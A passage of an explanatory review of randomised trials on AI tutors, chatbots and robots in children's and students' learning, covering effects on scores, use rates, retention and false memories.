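The storybook trials compared dialogue with no dialogue, so their results can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the replies. The cartoon trial made this possible by including a group that heard the same questions with stock replies. Children who received responsive feedback scored highest.

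| Version | Children | Average score out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with responsive feedback | 81 | 28.41 |
| Same questions with stock replies | 79 | 26.87 |
| Ordinary broadcast | 86 | 25.06 |

The gap between the top and bottom groups shrinks from 0.39 SD to 0.32 SD after adjustment, partly because the broadcast group happened to be slightly younger and to know slightly less science at the start. These differences made the responsive version look a little better than it was.

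Children scored 0.17 SD higher with questions and stock replies than with the ordinary broadcast, and responsive feedback added another 0.16 SD. The evidence for the effect of responsive feedback is weaker, because its plausible range runs from almost zero to about 0.32 SD.

The team also analysed recall and transfer separately. The figures below are adjusted gaps in SD.

| Advantage of responsive feedback over | Recall | Transfer |
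|---|---|---|
| Ordinary broadcast | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Same questions with stock replies | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The responsive version clearly improved both recall and transfer compared with the broadcast. The second result is encouraging because a child who had only memorised Elinor's explanations would have struggled with the transfer questions. The responsive version's advantage over stock replies was not significant for recall (p = 0.056) or transfer (p = 0.13) on its own. We can't conclude that feedback helps recall more than transfer, since the estimated advantages (0.19 for recall and 0.15 for transfer) differ by much less than the margin of error.

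### How children's answers changed

Responsive feedback also kept children talking. Over the whole session, they answered 78% of Elinor's questions at the first attempt when she responded to what they said, and 69% when she gave stock replies.

Both groups had received the same instructions, and at the first question the children could not yet know whether Elinor would respond to what they said. That question was answered by 72% of the responsive group and 81% of the stock-reply group, a difference that was not significant. After that, the trends in the two groups clearly differed. In the responsive group, the odds of answering rose by 5% with each question. For a child who started with a 72% chance of answering, this would mean a chance of about 81% ten questions later. In the stock-reply group, the odds were nearly flat, falling by 0.5% per question.

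The response rate may have dropped early despite the nearly flat trend. In the stock-reply group, 81% of children answered the first question, but children answered only 69% of questions overall, so some may have lost interest as soon as they noticed that Elinor wasn't listening. A model that assumes steady change would not detect such a drop. But children answered some questions far more often than others, so the first question may just have been easy.

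First answers were the same length on average in both groups. Xu and colleagues suspect that children who got stock replies were repeating themselves, because Elinor waited ten seconds before responding and the children thought she had not heard.

Hints turned only about one missed question in six into a correct answer, if silence counts as a miss. Children in the responsive group answered 45% of questions correctly at first and 54% after a follow-up question. When a hint failed, Elinor usually explained the answer herself. The benefit of responsive feedback may therefore come less from children correcting their own mistakes than from hearing more explanation or feeling that someone was listening. To find out, researchers would need to give each group the same amount of explanation.

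Evidence from other experiments is mixed on how much responsiveness matters. Xu and colleagues describe one by Calvert and others in which a hidden experimenter controlled the cartoon character Dora. Preschoolers scored 0.69 SD higher in mathematics when Dora corrected their mistakes than when she asked the same questions without correcting them, about four times the effect of Elinor's feedback. A human operator doesn't mishear children, and a wrong answer in arithmetic is easier to identify and correct than a muddled explanation of why snakes shed their skin.

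By contrast, *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* (2020) found no advantage for a reader who could respond. The same two women read a picture book in person, by video chat or in a recording that left pauses for the child, and asked the same ten scripted questions each time. Children learned roughly the same amount in all three conditions. Good questions may therefore provide much of the benefit even when nobody is listening. However, this study, like the comparison of agent and adult, cannot prove that the conditions were equally effective.

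### Mistaken ideas

Children can also come away from a science programme with a wrong idea that a total score does not identify. A conference poster from April 2026, *Examining Children's Scientific Misconceptions from an Educational Video*, studied this with the *Elinor Wonders Why* episode about reptiles shedding their skin. The researchers randomly assigned 124 children aged four to seven to the ordinary episode, the version with stock replies, the version with responsive feedback, or a version in which a person talked with them.

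The children's misconceptions fell into five types. The most common, at 42.7%, came from incomplete observation, and another 25.6% came from the child's earlier experiences. Children who talked with the responsive Elinor had the fewest misconceptions, at 11.6%.

It is unclear whether that figure is a share of the children or of all the misconceptions. If it is a share of the misconceptions, four groups of equal size and understanding would each have had about 25%. The result makes sense, because an agent can correct a wrong idea only if the child voices it and the agent recognises it. But a person can also recognise and correct a wrong idea that a child voices, so this does not explain why the agent did better than the human partner. The difference could be due to chance, since each group had only about 30 children if the groups were equal in size.

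### Beyond the story just heard

In both the original storybook trial and the cartoon trial, researchers tested children immediately afterwards, and only on the book or episode they had just followed. The results do not show how long the learning lasted, or that children know more science in general or understand stories better. Two scripted episodes are too little teaching to expect these broader gains.

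A longer trial, *We are stronger together* (Zeng, Geng and colleagues, 2026), measured a broader skill in 203 Chinese kindergarteners, who were just over five on average. Over four weeks, the children heard repeated readings of four storybooks about mathematics. The researchers randomly assigned them to dialogic reading with a parent, with a robot, or with both together, or to ordinary reading with a parent. They then tested the children's mathematical language, which the books taught directly, and their numeracy, which was less closely tied to the stories.

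Children who read with both a parent and a robot improved most in mathematical language and numeracy. Reading with the robot alone improved mathematical language by less and did not improve numeracy. An agent may therefore be more useful as an addition to a parent than as a replacement, at least for skills that apply beyond the book.

But a research assistant secretly operated the robot during the joint sessions, so the children in that group had a second adult, besides their parent, who could follow the conversation and choose a sensible moment to join in. Without an operator, a robot might interrupt the parent, mishear the child or repeat a question the parent had just asked. Families would need to try the joint sessions with a robot that works by itself before anyone could recommend buying one.

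## Do pupils learn more with AI tutors at school?

Once children can read and type, an agent can help them with schoolwork as well as stories. An AI tutor is a program that guides a pupil through a subject or a set of exercises, usually in text. Older tutors offered hints that people had written in advance. Newer ones are chatbots based on language models and can respond to a pupil's own working.

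One of the best-known AI tutors is Khanmigo, on the American learning website Khan Academy. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, 2026) describes how it works during an exercise. Pupils usually answer four or seven questions in a row, and the site marks each answer immediately. Khanmigo has access to the question on the screen and the pupil's progress with it, so a pupil can ask for help without explaining the problem. It is meant to ask guiding questions and withhold the answer. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) paraphrases an exchange with a pupil who was finding the area of a triangle and had written 48. Khanmigo asked how the pupil got that number, and the pupil answered 6 × 8. Khanmigo then explained that this was the area of a rectangle and asked what the next step was for a triangle.

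### What a trial of a tutor tests

To isolate the tutor's effect, researchers have to keep time and material the same and change only the tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) comes close to this for the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. Students took a first test, spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes, and then had an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, assigned at random. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

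Other trials test an AI tutor together with extra teaching time. One example is the World Bank's after-school programme in Nigeria. Google's researchers cite its 2025 evaluation as a sign that AI can support pupils effectively. If the comparison group gets no extra lessons, such a trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the AI rather than the added teaching.

A third kind of trial tests the effect of giving pupils access to a tutor and letting them decide whether to use it. *Access is Not Enough* describes two randomised trials of an AI reading platform in American elementary schools. Although the schools set aside time for it, nearly half of the pupils working without a human helper never used the platform, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week. A trial like this may show no effect even if the tutor teaches well.

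Three large trials published in 2026 had very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial of Google's chatbot Gemini in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo in Hamilton County, Tennessee. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a study assistant with undergraduates at the University of Maryland, so its results concern adults.

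| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 12 schools | Pupils in remedial maths at 18 middle schools (6,902 results over five terms) | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| Unit assigned by chance | Class | Year group within a school | Instructor |
| Comparison group | Usual maths lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
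| Use | About 15 hours over eight weeks | 5.7 hours in the first year, 10.8 in the second | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Outcome | Maths test from an outside firm | The district's regular maths test | Final course grades |
| Organiser or funder | Google and Fab AI | Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and the research network J-PAL | The university, which built the assistant |
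| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 SD per school year | −0.37 SD among sections of the same course |

### Gemini in lessons led by a teacher

The Sierra Leonean classes used Guided Learning, a feature of Gemini designed to lead pupils towards an answer with questions. Teachers were meant to use it in two of their four weekly maths periods, or 12 hours in all. They set the aims of each lesson and wrote questions to start the conversations. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked at a shared tablet or computer, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up. Teachers in the comparison classes received the same one-day training but taught their usual lessons.

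Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 SD more, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, because the researchers assigned 48 whole classes rather than 1,763 individual pupils. Pupils in the same class share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated pupils.

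Google's team equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The number of years is high because the implied typical gain in those countries is low, at about 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year. It does not mean the class covered more than a year of the curriculum in eight weeks.

The team also reports that completing the full 12 hours raised scores by 0.38 SD. This figure needs care. About 69% of pupils reached 12 hours, and

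0.258 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.37,

so the larger estimate credits almost the entire gain to those pupils, as if the others had learned nothing from Gemini. That is unlikely, since many of them also used it. The team's separate estimate of 0.016 SD per hour would give only about 0.19 SD for 12 hours. The overall effect of 0.258 SD is the safest figure to use, because it includes everyone in the Gemini classes however much they used it.

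Google was testing its own product, but it made the result more credible by registering the analysis in advance and hiring the firm Oxford MeasurEd to write and run the tests. The firm also scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Missing scores are a modest concern. The AEA RCT Registry, a public record of trials in economics, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and a balanced panel of 1,423, presumably those who took both tests.

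The trial shows that these lessons worked better than the usual ones, but the lessons differed in more than the chatbot. Pupils also worked in pairs, used devices and followed a planned sequence that ended in discussion. Google's team says the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's. Teaching time may also have differed slightly. Some classes logged more than 24 hours with Gemini, but the maths timetable allowed only 24 hours over eight weeks, so those classes must have continued for longer or added sessions.

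### A tutor that pupils seldom asked

In Tennessee, the pupils were behind in maths and already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three year groups in each school to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The site used each pupil's latest test results to set exercises at the right level. Extra teaching cannot explain the gains, because the program used time the school had already set aside, and attendance was 94% both among pupils who used it and among those who didn't.

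Pupils made small gains, rising 1.3 percentile ranks per term compared with the other year groups. Over a school year the effect was 0.06 SD, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.13 SD. The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more, but the difference between years was not significant. Results from the state's own test, which the researchers had named in advance as an equally important outcome, are not yet available.

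Records from the second year show that pupils did not write to Khanmigo often. Of 563 pupils, 96% wrote to it at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Clicking a suggested question counted as writing. The messages break down as follows:

| What the pupil sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
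| A bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Pupils who give bare answers may not be lazy, because some of the tutor's questions, such as "what is the length of this side?", need only a number. The difficulty was getting pupils to start a conversation after a mistake. Once they had started one, the median pupil sent three messages.

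Oreopoulos and Low conclude that most of the gain came from well-chosen practice. An hour on the site raised scores by about 0.007 SD, compared with 0.005 SD in earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor, and 0.009 SD in the classes that used it most efficiently. Within the Khanmigo group, pupils who mastered more skills improved more, but those who chatted more did not improve more after accounting for the number of skills they mastered.

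This is reasonable but indirect evidence. A test of Khanmigo itself would need a comparison group that used Khan Academy with the tutor switched off, and the comparison year groups did not do this. The estimate per hour is also imprecise. Its plausible range runs from roughly zero to 0.015 SD, which is compatible with the tutor making a useful contribution or none. Low use is the stronger argument, because the tutor can't explain mistakes to pupils who never use it.

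Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, gives most weight to a different figure from the same trial, a gain of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation (*What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*). This second-year estimate adjusts for pupils who had left the remedial programme. Like the larger figure from Sierra Leone, it relies on an assumption, in this case that pupils stopped benefiting when they left. The programme cost about $15 per pupil per year, so even the smaller estimate could justify the expense. Intensive human tutoring produces larger gains, about 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year, but costs several thousand dollars per pupil.

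### Lower grades at a university

The Maryland assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructor chose. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university's provost asked Liu to study the assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. Half of the 30 instructors added it to their course sites in the autumn of 2025, and the others taught without it.

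Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to the AI tutor, and recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 SD lower. A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, adds that grades were 0.29 SD lower across all courses, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

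It is hard to see how the assistant could have done this much damage. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If use was similar in the sections of the same course, and if only users were affected, their grades would have had to fall by

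0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD.

An average student would drop below 99% of the comparison group. Asking a chatbot a few questions is very unlikely to do that.

Access might have affected even students who never opened the assistant. For instance, they might have taken it as permission to use ChatGPT for coursework, or their instructors might have changed how they taught. Liu and colleagues argue that the result must be interpreted in light of the other AI tools available to students, but the trial did not vary access to those tools. The result could also be due to chance. Course grades, unlike scores on an outside test, depend on the instructor, and with only 15 instructors on each side, a few strict markers or demanding courses in one group could shift the average considerably.

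The trial is therefore much better evidence that students ignored the assistant than that it harmed them. The university seems to have interpreted the results cautiously too, since *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that it is holding off on a wider release.

### Other recent trials

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found the opposite in a larger university experiment. Researchers encouraged instructors to build whatever AI tools they thought would help their own classes. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters, and the tools improved their learning. Participation did not change, whereas it dropped steeply at Maryland. The result makes it hard to argue that AI in a course generally harms adult students. But the instructors created many different tools, so the average effect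 does not identify a design that another university could copy.

A much smaller trial tested an AI tutor under close human supervision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) involved 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. When a pupil's answer to a maths question showed a misunderstanding, a text chat opened with either a human tutor or an AI whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. Pupils did at least as well with the checked AI as with the human tutor. Oreopoulos and Low note that the platform presented the tutor as human in both cases and started the chat itself, so the trial avoided the problem they met in Tennessee. But it also lost the cost advantage of an AI tutor that works alone, because a person had to read every message. *Research Notes*, from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, also raises the question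 of what pupils lose when they have less personal contact with a tutor.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 experiments with chatbots based on language models and similar tools, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29 SD. Such averages may be too high if trials with disappointing results go unpublished. Still, the results from Tennessee and Sierra Leone are both compatible with this range, given their own uncertainty.

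### Why the results differ

The true effects in the two school trials could be the same. The estimates, 0.26 and 0.06 SD, differ by 0.20 SD, but combining their margins of error gives a plausible range for the difference from slightly below zero to about 0.44 SD. The trials also used different scales. Oreopoulos and Low divided by the spread of scores among all pupils at the schools, and dividing by the smaller spread in the comparison group would raise their second-year effect from 0.08 to 0.12 SD.

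If the effects do differ, hours are an obvious place to start, yet they explain less than one might expect. Pupils in Tennessee practised for 10.8 hours in the second year, not far short of the 15 hours in Sierra Leone. At the second-year rate of 0.0079 SD per hour, another four hours would have brought them to

15 × 0.0079 ≈ 0.12 SD,

which is less than half of the Sierra Leonean gain. But an hour meant something different in each place. A Sierra Leonean pair spent it in conversation with Gemini, and most pupils in Tennessee spent it answering exercises alone. Time spent talking with the tutor could still explain much of the gap.

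None of the three trials randomly assigned pupils to different amounts of use, and comparing heavy and light users within a trial can't establish whether more use leads to more learning. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) studied an AI tutor for GCSE science, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Each extra question a pupil answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test, and the tutor's estimated benefit grew when the researchers counted only pupils who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions. But they warn that pupils who answer more questions may simply be more motivated. Barshay reports a similar comparison in Arizona, where 6,000 middle-school pupils had a maths tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who solved fewer, but the pupils weren't randomly assigned,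 so the gap may reflect a difference in motivation.

Supervision probably matters, but having an adult in the room is not enough, since the Tennessee sessions had one too. In Sierra Leone the teacher did more, choosing the topic, writing the opening questions and making the conversation with Gemini the main activity of the lesson. Pupils didn't have to admit they were confused and ask for help, which struggling pupils often avoid doing. Every Gemini class had this structure, so the trial doesn't show how well Gemini would have worked without it, or how well the same structure would have worked with a good textbook.

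Trials that vary the support but keep the software the same are better evidence. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. All the schools had Khan Academy, and the experiment tested whether stronger organisation and support would make pupils use it more and learn more from it. The learning gains were large. In the American reading trials, in-person helpers whose job was to keep pupils engaged increased use of the AI platform, but Oreopoulos and Low report that achievement did not rise. The results may differ because of what the adults did, or because the American pupils spent little time reading even with help.

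The results may also differ because the AI tutors were compared with different alternatives. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, Gemini was compared with ordinary lessons. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used other maths software in at least some of their comparison sessions, so Khan Academy was partly compared with programs that already gave pupils exercises and immediate feedback. Earlier research on maths software also found the largest effects where it replaced especially weak teaching. Comparing results from the two countries can't test this explanation because almost everything else differs too, but a trial could do so by giving pupils at the same schools either an AI tutor, conventional software or ordinary lessons.

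Tutor design explains little of the difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee, since both tutors asked questions and held back answers. Only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. A minor design change also may not get pupils to write to a tutor more often. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by itself soon after an exercise page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it. Having to click to open it was therefore probably not what had stopped them.

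Some experiments give everyone the same tutor to isolate the effect of a design choice. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 770 secondary-school students in Taiwan learned the programming language Python with the same chatbot. Half received problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose each problem for the others based on their code and their conversations with the tutor. The personalised sequence raised final exam scores by 0.15 SD, apparently because students worked harder on the problems. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* describes an experiment in Tennessee with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils learning fractions. Researchers varied whether pupils had an AI tutor and whether they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Pupils learned slightly more when they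 had both the tutor and the rule. How problems are chosen and when pupils can move on may matter as much as the chatbot's explanations.

So few students used the assistant at Maryland that its answers can hardly explain the fall in grades, though giving answers too readily could plausibly harm learning. The assistant gave direct answers unless an instructor changed the setting, and only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students. Nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. An experiment in Turkish secondary schools is better evidence that ready answers can harm learning, because it compared the exam results of pupils who had used two versions of a chatbot, and the pupils took those exams without help.

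Restricting access to an AI tutor does not reliably improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam with money at stake. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD compared with the textbook alone. Students who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who had to read alone first. Being able to ask questions as they arose seems to have helped these adults, although younger pupils may be more tempted to skip the reading.

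### Stronger and weaker pupils

In Sierra Leone, the Gemini lessons helped stronger pupils more than weaker ones, although supporters of AI tutors often hope that they will help pupils who have fallen behind and whose families cannot pay for a human tutor. The benefit grew by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each SD that a pupil scored higher on the first test. If the pattern is a straight line, a pupil one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, while a pupil one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD.

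Google's team suspects that a lack of motivation, reading skill or familiarity with computers held weaker pupils back. Pupils need all three for a typed conversation before they can start on the mathematics. Sharing a device may have added to the problem if the more confident pupil in a pair did most of the typing while the other watched.

The Tennessee trial covered only pupils who needed remedial help. The effect did not vary clearly with their earlier scores, but the margins of error were wide enough to hide a moderate difference. In Taiwan, the personal sequence helped beginners more than students who already knew some Python, and students from less elite schools also appeared to gain more, according to The Hechinger Report. All the students had volunteered for the course and many were highly motivated, so the beginners were new to programming rather than struggling at school.

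Differences in how the lessons set difficulty may explain part of the contrast. The algorithm in Taiwan adjusted each problem to the student, while teachers in Sierra Leone prepared one lesson for the whole class. A weak pupil may not have learned what was taught two years earlier, and a tutor that starts with this week's topic is then of limited use. Researchers could test this by having Gemini start at each pupil's level in half of the same classrooms. They would also need to give each pupil a device, or they would again be unable to tell which pupil in a pair had been learning.

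## What is remembered later, and can it be false?

A pupil who solves an equation with a chatbot's help may be unable to solve a similar one alone, and one who can do so that afternoon may forget how within a month. Researchers therefore need to distinguish performance with help, learning (tested immediately, without help) and retention (tested after a delay). Most of the storybook and cartoon trials tested children straight after the session, so they measured learning but not retention.

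An invented example shows how the three can differ. Two similar classes each do 20 exercises on percentages. In one class, pupils are allowed to use a chatbot, and on average they work out ten answers themselves and copy seven more from it. Pupils in the other class get 12 right and learn something from going over their mistakes.

| Average correct answers out of 20 | Class with a chatbot | Class without |
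|---|---|---|
| Practice | 17 | 12 |
| Test the same afternoon, no help | 10 | 13 |
| Test a month later, no help | 6 | 10 |

Pupils who use the chatbot get five more answers right during practice than those who don't, but when they work alone they get three fewer right that afternoon and four fewer a month later. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would therefore overestimate the chatbot's benefit. A chatbot could raise all three scores, for example if pupils asked it to explain a step they had misunderstood and then did the next exercise by themselves.

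In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui draws on two psychological ideas that predict the pattern in the table. Cognitive offloading means using an outside tool for mental work, such as recalling a fact or planning an answer. Desirable difficulties are obstacles that make studying slower and less accurate but improve memory later, such as trying to recall something before looking it up. A chatbot that answers immediately removes many of these obstacles.

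### The Turkish school experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) compared performance with help and learning without it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey took part. During maths practice, one group used an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4. A second used a tutor version, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had no chatbot and used textbooks and other traditional materials. All three groups then took an exam without help.

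The table sets the average score of the group without a chatbot at 100.

| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Tutor version with hints | 227 | About 100 |

The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores, but its users did about as well on the exam as pupils who had never had a chatbot. The hints therefore prevented the harm but produced no detectable gain in learning. Both chatbots would have seemed very effective if only practice scores had been measured.

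The 17% loss is a share of the comparison group's average score. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports the same effect as −0.19 SD. The two figures are consistent if the standard deviation of individual exam scores was nearly as large as the average. In standard deviations, the loss is modest and similar in size to many of the gains reported for AI tutors.

### Why the hints mattered

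Most pupils using the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The chatbot was correct only 51% of the time, and pupils copied its wrong answers without noticing the errors. Pupils using the tutor version had to attempt the problems themselves, because it gave only a hint when asked for the answer.

The two versions also differed in their access to teachers' knowledge of the problems. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot may have learned less because they skipped the work or because they saw so many faulty solutions, and these explanations cannot be distinguished from the difference in exam scores alone. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so a newer chatbot would be safer if faulty solutions caused the harm, but it could be just as harmful if the cause was skipping the work, and pupils would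 have even less reason to check its reliable answers.

The exam, which pupils took without the chatbot, is weak evidence about long-term memory. According to an earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, they took it at the end of the practice session. The gap might have grown over the following month, or closed once pupils revised for their real exams. Pupils who used the tutor version had also solved far more problems correctly during practice, which might have helped them remember the methods for longer. A similar unannounced exam for all three groups a month later would have tested both possibilities.

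### Children tested weeks later

Most delayed tests with children come from research on robots that teach languages. In a Dutch trial published in 2019, Vogt and colleagues taught kindergarteners English words in a series of lessons, using either a tablet and a robot tutor or the tablet alone. Children learned words either way, and adding the robot did not detectably improve their scores, including on a test some weeks later.

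In a newer experiment, described in *Robots and Children that Learn Together*, Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues (2025) had children teach the robot instead. They worked with 58 children aged eight and nine at a British primary school and analysed data from 53. The children first had an ordinary lesson on French words for parts of the body and on French articles, such as "le" and "la". Two days later, they practised one topic by teaching a small humanoid robot and the other alone on a tablet.

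The robot began by guessing. For each question it chose one of three answers, and the child pressed a button to mark the choice right or wrong. The program kept a score for every possible answer and updated it with the rule

new score = old score + α × (feedback − old score),

where feedback is +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong", and α sets how fast the robot learns. If α were 0.5, an answer that started at 0 would rise to 0.5 after one "right" and to 0.75 after two. The robot then favoured the answers with the highest scores, so it improved only if the child marked it accurately. Children's marking was 89% accurate for vocabulary and 74% for grammar.

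Straight after the session, the robot and tablet groups did not differ significantly on either topic. Two weeks later, children who had taught the robot vocabulary scored 0.90 points higher than they had just before the session, while those who had practised alone scored 1.70 points lower. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, so the difference is

(0.90 + 1.70) ÷ 4.4 ≈ 0.6 SD.

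Most of this difference arose because the tablet group forgot words from the lesson; the robot group gained little. An immediate test alone would not have shown the difference.

The result is still fragile. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to more than 1 SD, and vocabulary after two weeks was the only one of the four main comparisons to reach significance. According to the paper's abstract, the benefit was strongest for grammar, but the results show no significant difference there. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* also reports that children who knew less at the start gained more from teaching the robot. But these children had more room to improve, and some had probably scored low on the first test by chance and would have done better on the next one anyway.

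The experiment also can't show that children need a robot. Children who taught the robot spent more than twice as long on each question as those working alone, and they went over wrong answers with it while it pointed to the relevant part of its body. An animated pupil on the tablet might have worked as well if children had marked its answers and spent the same time on them. Together with the Dutch result, this suggests that what a child does during practice matters more than whether a robot is present.

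### Adults tested the next day

Alavi and colleagues compared an essay, a chatbot and a text-based game on the same environmental topics. Straight after the session, the 43 participants rated how much they felt they had learned on a scale from 1 to 5. They took a quiz 24 hours later. It had five scored questions on facts that every format had presented, and two unscored ones on facts that nobody had seen, to discourage guessing and looking things up.

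| | Felt they had learned (out of 5) | Quiz the next day (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 4.07 | 2.07 |
| Chatbot | 4.29 | 2.93 |
| Game | 3.30 | 2.60 |

People who played the game reported learning less than people who read the essay, but they answered more questions correctly. Alavi and colleagues suggest that a game makes people process facts more actively even though it feels less like a lesson. But the groups were small, and the differences in quiz scores were not statistically significant. The only clearly significant difference in how much people felt they had learned was between the chatbot and the game.

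The formats also took different amounts of time. Games lasted about 13 minutes on average and chats under ten, while essay readers could leave much sooner. Extra time with the material might explain the higher scores in both interactive groups. Within those groups, quiz scores were not meaningfully associated with session length or how much people wrote, although the sample was too small to detect a modest association.

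### A week and six weeks later

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a larger trial by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes with 210 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade the use of ChatGPT and other AI tools. Everyone then took a short test without help, and 97% returned about a week later for a longer one.

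Students who could use AI scored 0.25 SD higher on the immediate test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for around 40% of that gain. According to supervisors' observations and students' admissions, about 18% of those with AI access broke the rules by consulting outside sources during a test, compared with 5% of the others.

A week later, the students who had been allowed AI answered 3.7 percentage points more questions correctly, from a base of 49.3%. The paper reports this effect as 0.27 SD in its introduction and 0.20 SD in its results. The smaller figure is more consistent with the paper's statement that the advantage had faded by about a fifth. That effect falls just short of statistical significance, so the trial is better evidence that AI did not seriously harm memory over a week than that AI improved it.

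Students who mainly asked the chatbot for explanations did better on the immediate test. Those who mainly had it draft text wrote better essays that day, but their advantage disappeared a week later, when nobody could use AI. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so these differences may come from the students themselves rather than from how they used it.

Students who had not been allowed to use AI overestimated how much it would have helped them. After the ten-question test, they guessed that it would have earned them 2.5 more correct answers, but the actual effect was 0.4. Students who had used AI were more accurate, guessing 0.3.

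Barcaui found a much less favourable result after a longer delay. He randomly assigned 120 business undergraduates to study artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or with traditional methods only. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the other group. The difference was 11 percentage points (0.68 SD), with a plausible range of roughly 4 to 18 points.

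The reported statistics imply that only about 85 of the 120 students took part in this comparison. Losing almost a third of a sample can undo the benefit of random assignment. For example, if weaker students in the traditional group were more likely to miss the final test, that group's average would look too high.

Shorter study time may also explain why students who use AI remember less. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests*, writes that AI can speed up initial learning. Students who finish sooner and stop studying would probably remember less even if the chatbot had no effect on their thinking. At Middlebury, both groups spent about the same time on the task, because AI users seem to have used some of the time they saved on drafting to read and search.

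The two trials may therefore be compatible. A chatbot could help people learn more in a fixed half-hour and still leave them worse off when they decide how long to study. The harm might also take longer than a week to appear. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to fix the study time for some students, leave it open for others, and test both groups after one week and again after six.

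### How a question can change a memory

All these tests count forgotten facts as failures, but people can also remember things that never happened. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer. People watched film of a car accident and then estimated how fast the cars were going. Their estimates depended on whether they were asked about cars that had "hit", "bumped" or "contacted" each other.

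A question can also plant a false detail by taking it for granted. Suppose a witness saw robbers arrive on foot, and an interviewer asks whether there was a security camera where the robbers left their car. While thinking about the camera, the witness may accept the car without noticing, and may later remember a car but not that the interviewer suggested it. A misleading summary of an article can have the same effect, because readers may lose track of which details came from the article and which from the summary.

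### A chatbot questions witnesses

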